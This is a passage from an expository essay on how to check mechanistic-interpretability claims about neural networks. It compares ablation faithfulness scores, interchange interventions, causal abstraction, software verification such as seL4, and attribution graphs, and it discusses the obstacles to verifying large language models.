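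The second experiment used candidates from four discovery algorithms. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. With resampled signals, the score misranked 13.2% of the pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. A researcher who used the score to choose between two candidates from the same algorithm would therefore sometimes discard the better one.

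Geng and colleagues also used ten networks from InterpBench, a benchmark in which each network has a known neural circuit. In one network, the known circuit matched the network's answers 99.9% of the time. When ablated activations were replaced with zeros, 129 of 180 edited candidates scored higher than the known circuit, although they matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Only two candidates scored higher with resampled activations, and none did with average activations.

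This is the most striking result, because the benchmark's designers had specified the mechanism. The compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied suggests a possible explanation. The known neural circuit may leave out parts that supply constant signals, and setting those parts to zero would remove the signals. In that case, the benchmark's answer key and the score use different criteria for what belongs in the neural circuit.

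### How much worse is "worse"?

Many of the misrankings among discovered candidates involved small differences. The median loss under resampling was 0.67 percentage points. For a task with one answer per prompt, that is two of the 300 answers from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, and another sample of prompts could easily reverse such a small difference. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of five points or more. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate partly because its candidates were hard to tell apart. On Greater-Than, for example, they averaged 99.7%.

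The two measures also look at different things. The faithfulness score compares probabilities, while the measure of behaviour counts matching answers. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%:

| | Mary | John | KL divergence from network | Same answer as network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 48% | 52% | 0.01 | No |
| Candidate B | 85% | 15% | 0.25 | Yes |

A ranks higher on faithfulness because its probabilities are closer to the network's, and B ranks higher on the measure of behaviour because it gives the same answer as the network. Both rankings are valid, since "close to the network" can mean either.

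Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference and ask whether it matters in practice. They repeated the comparison with two other scores, which measure how strongly a candidate favours the correct answers. On the four published tasks, these misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs from the discovery algorithms, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence, so the problem isn't limited to KL divergence. But neither alternative counts matching answers, so the objection applies to them too.

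It can't explain the increase from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than, because only the replacement changed between those two figures. However, the measure of behaviour also uses resampled signals, which favours scores based on resampling. The increase therefore shows only that tests with zeros and tests with resampling disagree. A researcher who trusted zeros could use them to measure behaviour as well, and might then find that resampling misranks many pairs. For Greater-Than, the measure also counts valid year endings instead of agreement with the network, so a candidate gets no credit for reproducing the network's mistakes.

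Geng and colleagues defend their measure by noting that the ten known neural circuits score between 97% and 100% on it, and that candidates generally score lower the more components they replace. The published neural circuit for the indirect-object task scores 99%. These scores are reasonable evidence that the measure detects damage to a mechanism. The evidence is less convincing for the Python task, where the published neural circuit scores only 34% and three of the four algorithms found candidates that scored higher on average. The researchers claim only that faithfulness can misrank behaviour, not that their measure identifies the mechanism.

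Subject to these limits, the study gives good reason not to choose between neural circuits by a score based only on zero ablation. Scores based on resampling are still sometimes wrong, but the errors usually have little effect when the candidates are discovered circuits.

### Putting some signals back

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements caused many of the mistakes by changing the inputs of the components that remained. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a percentage point. They restored some of the intact network's signals at the same places for both candidates and checked whether the originally better candidate now scored higher. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, then tested the successful sets on new prompts.

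Restoring some of the removed signals reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. It isn't surprising that restoring 80% of the groups of signals can change a close ranking, since restoring all of them would turn both candidates into the whole network and give both a perfect score. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The median restoration at this level involved 17 connections into a single component.

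The results support the idea that a few missing inputs can decide which candidate scores higher. They would be more convincing with a control, since the study doesn't show how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, so they treat restoration as a way to diagnose the problem and not as a better score.

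### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

Researchers also run ablation tests the other way round. They disable the neural circuit and leave the rest of the network intact. If the behaviour disappears, they conclude that the neural circuit was necessary for it. *MechRL* (2026) includes this test among its checks that a discovered neural circuit is genuine, and also checks that a random circuit of the same size fails to reproduce the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026), a model rated how useful samples of data were. Zeroing the neural circuit reduced the correlation with the original ratings to below 0.1, while it stayed above 0.89 in the random comparisons.

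Neuroscientists use the same reasoning when they study brain damage. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested it on the 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand completely. Reverse engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope, recovered its netlist and built a simulator that could run old video games. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* still displayed their first picture.

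| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors the paper gives.)

Jonas and Kording consider it grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any one game. A transistor can be necessary for one game just because the other two don't depend on it before their first picture.

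The result of an ablation also depends on how the transistor is disabled. Jonas and Kording forced transistors to stay on rather than removing them. Suppose a transistor in an adder turns on to carry a 1 into the column worth 16. One game calculates 9 + 8, which needs the carry, and another calculates 1 + 2, which doesn't. If the transistor is stuck off, only the first game is affected, and it gets 1 instead of 17. If it is stuck on, only the second is affected, and it gets 19 instead of 3. The two experiments would link the same transistor to different games, and neither would show that it carries a digit.

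### From transistors to attention heads

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in that they are noisier, work in parallel and evolved. But they say brains also contain parts whose role changes with the situation, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. This is a fair warning, but failure on a processor doesn't prove that the methods fail elsewhere.

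Another objection is that booting a game involves too many operations at once. Jonas and Kording accept this, and suggest that they would have learned more if the processor had repeated a single calculation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to that by comparing sentences that differ only in their names, which lets them focus on how the network computes which name to output.

Neural networks can also compensate for disabled parts, which the 6502 did much less. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the lead for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. A researcher who relied on this test alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. Disabling parts can therefore make a component look specialised when it isn't, or unimportant when it normally contributes a lot to the output.

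To look for such hidden backups, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the neural circuit and from the whole network, and checked whether performance fell equally in both. It did when they chose the heads at random or by type. But a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the difference between the two was as large as 87% of the network's original lead, so the neural circuit left out something important even though it had passed the usual test.

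Besides ablation, their account of what the heads do draws on which words each head attends to and what it writes. When they fed a name into a name mover, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also predicted from this account that if the network relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the network preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name, the error rate was 0.4%.

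This is better evidence of function than a list of necessary heads, though Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found these sentences without studying the heads. A more direct test of the algorithm is to swap the internal variables it describes and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Running without the original

Recompiled source code needs no signals from the original program, so an engineer can delete the original binary and still run the recovered version. The recovered version depends on an operating system and libraries, but those work as usual. If the decompiler left out a necessary step, the recompiled program lacks it too, and a test that depends on that step can expose the error.

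The replacement signals in an ablation test can hide an omission from the proposed neural circuit. Wang and colleagues' averages already contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit favours one name over the other, given that a name comes next. This is reasonable to study, but it is only part of completing the sentence.

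Zero ablation comes closest to running the neural circuit alone, because zeros carry nothing over from the original network. But it also removes constant signals that the remaining components came to depend on during training. A decompiled program avoids this problem if its source code includes all the constants it needs.

Researchers could treat neural circuits the same way by including the averages in the description as fixed numbers. The neural circuit would then run on a stated type of sentence without the rest of the network, and the averages would count towards its size. Wang and colleagues computed separate averages for each sentence template, so a description covering many kinds of sentence could need many averages.

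The bounded proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover a whole range of replacement signals, but those signals come from the original network. The short programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers meet the stricter standard because they produce a prediction from the input string alone.

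## Does the same behaviour show the same mechanism?

A recovered program can match the original's output on every input and still compute it in a different way, as the two sorting programs did. Most reverse engineers don't mind, because they want a working equivalent. A claim about mechanism needs more evidence than matching outputs, because it is about what happens between input and output.

### Two programs for parity

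The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two programs that compute it:

- The p-program computes p = a XOR b, then returns p XOR c.
- The q-program computes q = b XOR c, then returns a XOR q.

| a, b, c | p | q | Output of both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
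| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs agree on all eight inputs, so no test of outputs can tell the programs apart.

Changing an intermediate value during a run can distinguish the two programs. On the input (1, 0, 0), the p-program computes p = 1. If we run it again on (0, 0, 0) but replace p with that 1, it returns 1 XOR 0, which is 1. On (1, 0, 0), the q-program computes q = 0. Copying this value into a run on (0, 0, 0) changes nothing, so the program still returns 0. The results differ because p depends on a and q doesn't.

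Both programs XOR three bits, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to edit one of them. Someone who wrongly believed that the q-program computed p would expect to cancel the effect of a by changing the intermediate value, without knowing c.

### Matching points in the seL4 proof

Software and hardware proofs do look inside programs. The proof about the two swapping flip-flops, for example, depended on an invariant that linked the states of the two designs. Software engineers often use a similar link called a *simulation relation*. This is a statement $R$ about a state of one program and a state of the other. Whenever $R$ holds and one program takes a step, the other must be able to reach a state in which $R$ holds again:

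$$R(s,t) \land (s \to s') \ \Rightarrow\ \exists t':\ (t \to^{*} t') \land R(s',t')$$

Here $s \to s'$ is one step of one program, and $t \to^{*} t'$ is any number of steps of the other. If $R$ holds at the start and guarantees equal results at the end, the programs return the same result whenever both finish.

Suppose a loop in C reads item number i of a list and adds 1 to i on each pass. The compiled loop may drop i and instead keep the memory address of the current item, adding 4 to it each time because each item takes up four bytes. The relation "address = start of list + 4i" holds on every pass.

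*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) used such relations to check the binary of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein, Sewell and others had already proved that the kernel's 9,500 lines of C meet its specification, but their proof assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly. The 2013 paper removed this assumption by proving that the binary refines the C code, in the same one-way sense that Alive2 uses.

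Their tool translates the C code and the binary into a common language and compares them one function at a time. If a function has no loops, a solver can compare the two versions directly. For a loop, the tool looks for a point in the C loop, a point in the binary loop and a relation between the variables there. It then proves by induction that every visit to the binary point corresponds to a visit to the C point at which the relation holds. The search is largely trial and error. The first candidate worked for 33 of the 43 loops, and the other ten took 15 attempts on average.

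| Compiler optimisation | Function pairs | Proved | Failed | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 260 | 234 | 0 | 26 |
| Level 2 | 225 | 145 | 18 | 62 |

Nearly all the aborted functions control the hardware directly, which the earlier proof about the C code didn't cover either. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, researchers have since built a version of the tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

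Most of the 18 failures happened because the tool found no matching points, usually after the compiler had restructured a loop. Sewell and colleagues note that such points need not exist. If the compiler moves a memory write from inside a loop to just before or after it, no matching points exist, even though the binary is correct.

In the seL4 proof, the matching points are only a means of proving that the C code and the binary behave alike. Any pair of points will do if the induction works, however odd the relation between the variables, and a binary without such points may still be correct. For a neural network, the relation is what the researcher is claiming, for instance that certain activations hold the value of p. An odd relation does no harm in the seL4 proof, but a researcher who relied on one could describe a mechanism the network doesn't have.

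### Interchange interventions

The corresponding theory for neural networks is *causal abstraction*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A researcher connects the two by proposing an *alignment*, which gives each variable in the algorithm a group of network activations and a rule for translating their values into values of that variable. The groups can't overlap, and the alignment may leave some activations out.

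The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if the two stay in step when someone interferes with them:

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(N_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

$N_i$ is the network with some activations fixed to new values, $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is, so the definition also requires an alignment.

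Researchers usually test the claim with *interchange interventions*, the operation used above on the parity programs. They run the network on a *source* input, copy the activations that supposedly hold a variable, and paste them into a run on a *base* input. They do the same with the variable in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

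Suppose a network works like the q-program, but a researcher claims that its intermediate activation holds p. There are 64 pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the claim predicts the output (p from the source) XOR (c from the base), while the network returns (a from the base) XOR (q from the source). The two outputs match for 32 pairs. The claim therefore predicts every ordinary output correctly, but its interchange accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing.

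*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with a small hand-written network. The network takes two pairs of bits and outputs yes if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

Two activations in the network's first layer are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). They are equal only when the first pair matches, because both are then zero, so the alignment uses them for "the first pair matches". Two more activations do the same for the other pair. The later layers in effect compute the score

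$$\big|\,|x_1-x_2| - |x_3-x_4|\,\big| - 0.99\,|x_1-x_2| - 0.99\,|x_3-x_4|$$

and the answer is yes if this is zero or less. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches and the score is −1.98, so the answer is yes. Now replace the first two activations with those from a run on (0, 0, 0, 0). The network then computes as if |x₁ − x₂| were 0, and the score becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer changes to no. The algorithm gives the same answer when "the first pair matches" changes from false to true.

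In an interchange test, researchers replace something inside the proposed mechanism and predict the new output, whereas a faithfulness score comes from replacing everything outside a neural circuit.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same operation to test whether differences that a claim treats as irrelevant affect the output. If an activation holds only p, replacing it with its value from any other input with the same p should leave the output unchanged. For example, p is 1 for both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In the q-program, the intermediate value is 0 for (1, 0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1, 0). Copying it from a run on (0, 1, 0) into a run on (1, 0, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0, which refutes the claim that the activation holds only p.

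### Many explanations for one network

A network can pass such tests for more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the XOR of two bits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search extensively for explanations.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" ran every possible circuit in a neural network as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations.

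They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

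Some of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the counts. Suppose a neuron adds its two input bits, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. It looks like an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and like an AND gate if only 2 does. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activations, but "this neuron holds the sum" is a better description. The method allowed only logic gates, which probably inflated the count. The 85 neural circuits may also include some that differ only in unnecessary parts.

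The perfect alignments are harder to explain away, because two different algorithms passed the interchange test on the same network. A researcher who had thought of only one of them would have seen a perfect score and no sign of an alternative.

It isn't clear how far this applies to large models. In the same study, networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working neural circuits in its last few layers alone.

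They suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter if people only want to predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The lack of a unique explanation does matter for a claim that the network uses one algorithm rather than another. In these experiments, simplicity couldn't single out one candidate.

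### When the map does the computing

An alignment needs a rule for reading the algorithm's variables from the network's activations. If the rule is complicated enough, it can do the computation that the network is supposed to do.

In the parity example, the p-program never computes q, but q can be calculated from p, a and c, because q = p XOR a XOR c. Suppose a researcher defines "the network's q" by this formula. To give q a new value while leaving a and c alone, the researcher changes p to q XOR a XOR c. The program then returns p XOR c, which equals a XOR q, the same output the q-program would give. With this definition, the p-program passes all 64 interchange tests for the wrong algorithm.

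Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a similar translation between two logic circuits and regard the circuits as two ways of dividing one system into variables. Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. If any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for neural networks. Any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, if the map between them is unrestricted. The theorem also assumes, mainly, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. Under these conditions, a map can in effect identify the input from the activations, look up what the algorithm would do, and choose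 new activations that produce the required output.

The theorem proves only that such maps exist. To see whether training could find them, Sutter and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, a common method that learns the map from examples. The method transforms a layer's activations, swaps some of the transformed values between runs and transforms the result back. Training adjusts the transformation until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually allow only rotations or similar linear transformations, but Sutter and colleagues also tried more flexible ones.

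"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports tests of Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With flexible maps between the models' activations and the algorithm, even models with random, untrained weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. The smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task, also matched the algorithm well. The untrained models can't have learned an algorithm for the task, so the maps must have supplied it.

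### Restricting the maps and changing the names

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This would block the trick with the parity programs, because XOR isn't linear and so a linear map can't compute q from a, b, c and p. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start.

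This supports using linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which maps to allow. However, the kind of new input matters, because the untrained models got their perfect scores on sentences held out from the map's training. The flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a general rule.

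An untrained network is also a useful control. If a map fits the algorithm equally well to random and trained weights, the fit is not evidence of what the network learned.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes.

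To see how a map can use this neuron wrongly, suppose the neuron's value g is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The same layer also stores a number n that is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" whenever n is positive. A 45-degree rotation replaces g and n with two new coordinates, proportional to g + n and n − g.

| | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
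| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
| Base, with g + n from the source | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |

The gender neuron is connected to nothing, but swapping g + n between the two sentences changes the verb to "are", even though both subjects are singular. This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. The swap works because g + n combines g, which differs between the sentences, with n, which controls the output.

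This claim would fail a complete test, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nothing is swapped. A false claim that correctly predicted the model's ordinary outputs would be harder to catch. Sutter and colleagues also found such parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing interchange tests is necessary but not sufficient for a mechanism claim to be true.

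Other researchers had answered a similar earlier objection by arguing that an intervention may legitimately use directions the network normally ignores. That is reasonable if the goal is to control the output, since the combined coordinate does change the verb, but it doesn't support the claim that the network itself uses gender to choose verbs.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

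A researcher can also ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Sun and Toneva published a method for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026). They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so the method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear formula can predict one's activations from the other's. If two networks use the same algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to a variant of itself.

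The method repeats this comparison $n$ times for each of the two networks and counts how often a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If the total is $s$, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If a network's own variant is closer half the time, as expected by chance, $s$ equals $n$ and the congruity is 1. If it is closer every time, $s$ equals $2n$ and the congruity is 0.

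Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, compiled each into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is good evidence that the method can detect differences in mechanism, because every network was at least 96% accurate and the variants of each algorithm had different architectures.

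Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found different neural circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. They suggest that researchers could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

These results are weaker evidence than those from the known algorithms. Models in the same family share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Models in the same family also share the same reported neural circuit, and those in different families don't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from that of a shared mechanism. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high congruity, which Sun and Toneva couldn't explain. They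 made the variants by changing components that earlier studies had left out of the neural circuits, so any mistakes in those neural circuits would carry over to the results.

A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or punctuation mark with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all predictions. It was higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend mostly on sentence structure, but not for articles or prepositions.

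Sun and Toneva also proved limits on what can be inferred from how similar two networks' activations are. If the activations differ greatly, even after allowing for differences in the networks' outputs and for how sensitive the activations are to small internal changes, the algorithms must differ too. But similar activations imply similar algorithms only if each algorithm leaves little freedom in how a network can implement it. A vague description such as "it finds the unrepeated name" leaves a lot of freedom, so two networks could both fit it and have similar activations while differing in the details.

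## What stands in the way for large language models?

The strictest checks on neural networks so far have worked on small networks with a single task. For a large language model, nobody has specified which texts a claim should cover, how closely two sets of probabilities must match, or where one part of the model ends and the next begins. The models are also much too large for current verifiers. Researchers have made some progress on each problem, partly by studying simplified copies instead of the models themselves.

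### Which texts should a claim cover?

A hardware engineer can determine a chip's domain from its wiring, since 64 input wires allow 2⁶⁴ possible inputs in each cycle. For an image network, a researcher can use all small changes to a picture as the domain, because a slightly darker 7 is still a 7. Text has no obvious equivalent, because a small change, such as adding "not" to a long contract, can reverse the meaning.

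One option is to pick a domain narrow enough to check completely. Suppose a researcher allows 100 names, 50 places and 50 gifts in the sentence about Mary and John. That makes 100 × 99 × 50 × 50 = 24,750,000 sentences, few enough to run a small model on all of them. The result would be certain for these sentences, but it wouldn't apply to a letter or a court transcript that mentions two people.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability research set out partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so the choice of test prompts matters a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", and current proofs fall far short of that.

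### How close is close enough?

A language model outputs a probability for every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The same model can give slightly different probabilities on two computers, because the computers may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If a test required the probabilities to match exactly, a model could fail it even when compared with an identical copy.

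Any larger tolerance can hide some of the model's behavior. A description that has to match every probability to within 0.01 could give zero probability to a token that begins a dangerous reply, even though the model chooses that token once in 200 times. If the model answers a million such prompts a day, the description misses 5,000 of these replies. A limit on KL divergence would exclude this description, because the divergence is infinite when a description gives zero probability to a token the model can produce. But a description that gave the token a chance of one in 10,000 could have a divergence of only about 0.015.

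Many interpretability experiments measure the rise in *loss* instead, where the loss on a token is −ln of the probability the model gave it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed a rise of 2.9%, which is 0.058 for a model whose average loss is 2. That rise could come from slightly worse predictions on every token, or from the model giving one token in 100 a probability about 330 times lower while the rest are unchanged.

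Small differences also add up over a long reply. If a description picks the same token as the model 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reproduces a 1,000-token reply only 37% of the time. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard error tolerance, and a tolerance that suits a claim about grammar may be useless for a claim about rare, dangerous replies.

### Networks too large to verify

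A verifier has to follow a range of inputs through a network. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative within that range, the verifier can split the problem into two cases. Splitting on thirty such ReLUs produces up to 2³⁰ cases, about a billion.

Attention adds another difficulty because it multiplies activations together. Suppose two activations are always equal and lie between −1 and 1. Their product can't be negative, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for a product of −1.

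Verification is limited by more than the number of weights. In 2022, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included problems on VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 Small, but those problems concerned small changes to particular images. Ladner and Althoff's proofs for GPT-2 still cover only one layer at a time. The largest Gemma 3 model, an open model from Google, has 27 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as GPT-2 Small.

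Verification would be easier if only a few neurons mattered for each token. inneratom-ai tested this on 23 open models by keeping the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. To stay within the 2.9% budget, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to 286,000 in the largest. In three other model families, the number rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.

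For a text of 1,000 tokens, the largest Gemma 3 model would therefore need nearly 300 million neuron activations. A verifier couldn't simply ignore the others either, because the 2.9% is an average over test text, and a neuron that hardly matters there might matter on an unusual input.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Researchers often study a *surrogate*, a more readable imitation of all or part of a network, like the substitute layers that Ladner and Althoff tested. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for an 18-layer language model at Anthropic by replacing the model's blocks of neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature in the transcoder reads the input to one block and can contribute to the output of that block and all later ones.

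For a given prompt, they then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. They keep each attention head's pattern as it was in the original model. This makes the contributions easy to calculate, but the graph doesn't show why the heads attended where they did.

The largest of these surrogates had the same most likely token as the original model on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*. That is far better than chance, since a model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. But if errors were independent, the surrogate would match ten tokens in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, and a programmer wouldn't accept recompiled code that matched the original so rarely.

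Attribution graphs avoid this problem by using a *local* replacement model. As Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, this version adds the surrogate's error back in. For a prompt $x_0$, the output of block $l$ is

$$m_l(x_0) = \hat{m}_l(x_0) + e_l$$

where $m_l$ is the original block, $\hat{m}_l$ is the transcoder's imitation and $e_l$ is the difference between them on this prompt. The local model always gives the original answer on $x_0$, because the error term makes up for anything the transcoder gets wrong. A transcoder that output only zeros would pass too, with the whole computation hidden in $e_l$. So the agreement is no evidence for the graph, and what matters is how much of the answer depends on the error terms.

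The gates that LOCA leaves untranslated still compute the right values on every input, whereas an error term is a list of numbers recorded on one prompt. Suppose a block outputs 10 on one prompt and the transcoder outputs 8, so the error is 2. If the block outputs 9 on another prompt and the transcoder outputs 5, adding the old error gives 7 instead of 9.

Researchers can get better evidence by intervening in the original model and checking whether its answer changes as the graph predicts. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe ten investigations of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models with up to about four billion parameters, so outsiders can test it.

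### A surrogate can skip a step

A surrogate can also reproduce the right answer through different steps than the model uses. Suppose a model finds the capital of the country containing Lyon in two steps. An early block turns "Lyon" into "France", and a later block turns "France" into "Paris". A cross-layer transcoder could imitate both blocks with one "Lyon" feature that writes "France" to the early output and "Paris" to the later one. Its graph would then show "Lyon" leading directly to "Paris".

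*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small network with a known mechanism. It finds that standard training can encourage the problem by penalising active features, since a shortcut may need fewer of them. In the Lyon example, the shortcut needs only a "Lyon" feature, while a faithful account also needs a "France" feature.

An interchange intervention would expose the shortcut. If a researcher replaces "France" with "Spain" between the two blocks of the original model, the answer should change to "Madrid", but the shortcut predicts that it will stay "Paris". The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour.

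### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can avoid surrogates by training a model that is easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

One of their tasks was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the neural circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the text. For tasks like this, the neural circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

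An explanation of a sparse model has no surrogate error, because it describes the model's own weights. It still needs the usual checks, since the researchers found these neural circuits by ablation. The bigger drawback is that sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

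Like the Discrete Transformer, a sparse model also gives only weak evidence about how an ordinary model does the same task. Gao and colleagues had early results from training a sparse model to match an existing ordinary one, but that sparse model is again a surrogate for the ordinary one.

### Are neurons the natural units?

Engineers check large designs in pieces, and Efe and colleagues found with netlists that where they divide a design matters. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neural networks don't naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. This was a main reason researchers trained surrogates.

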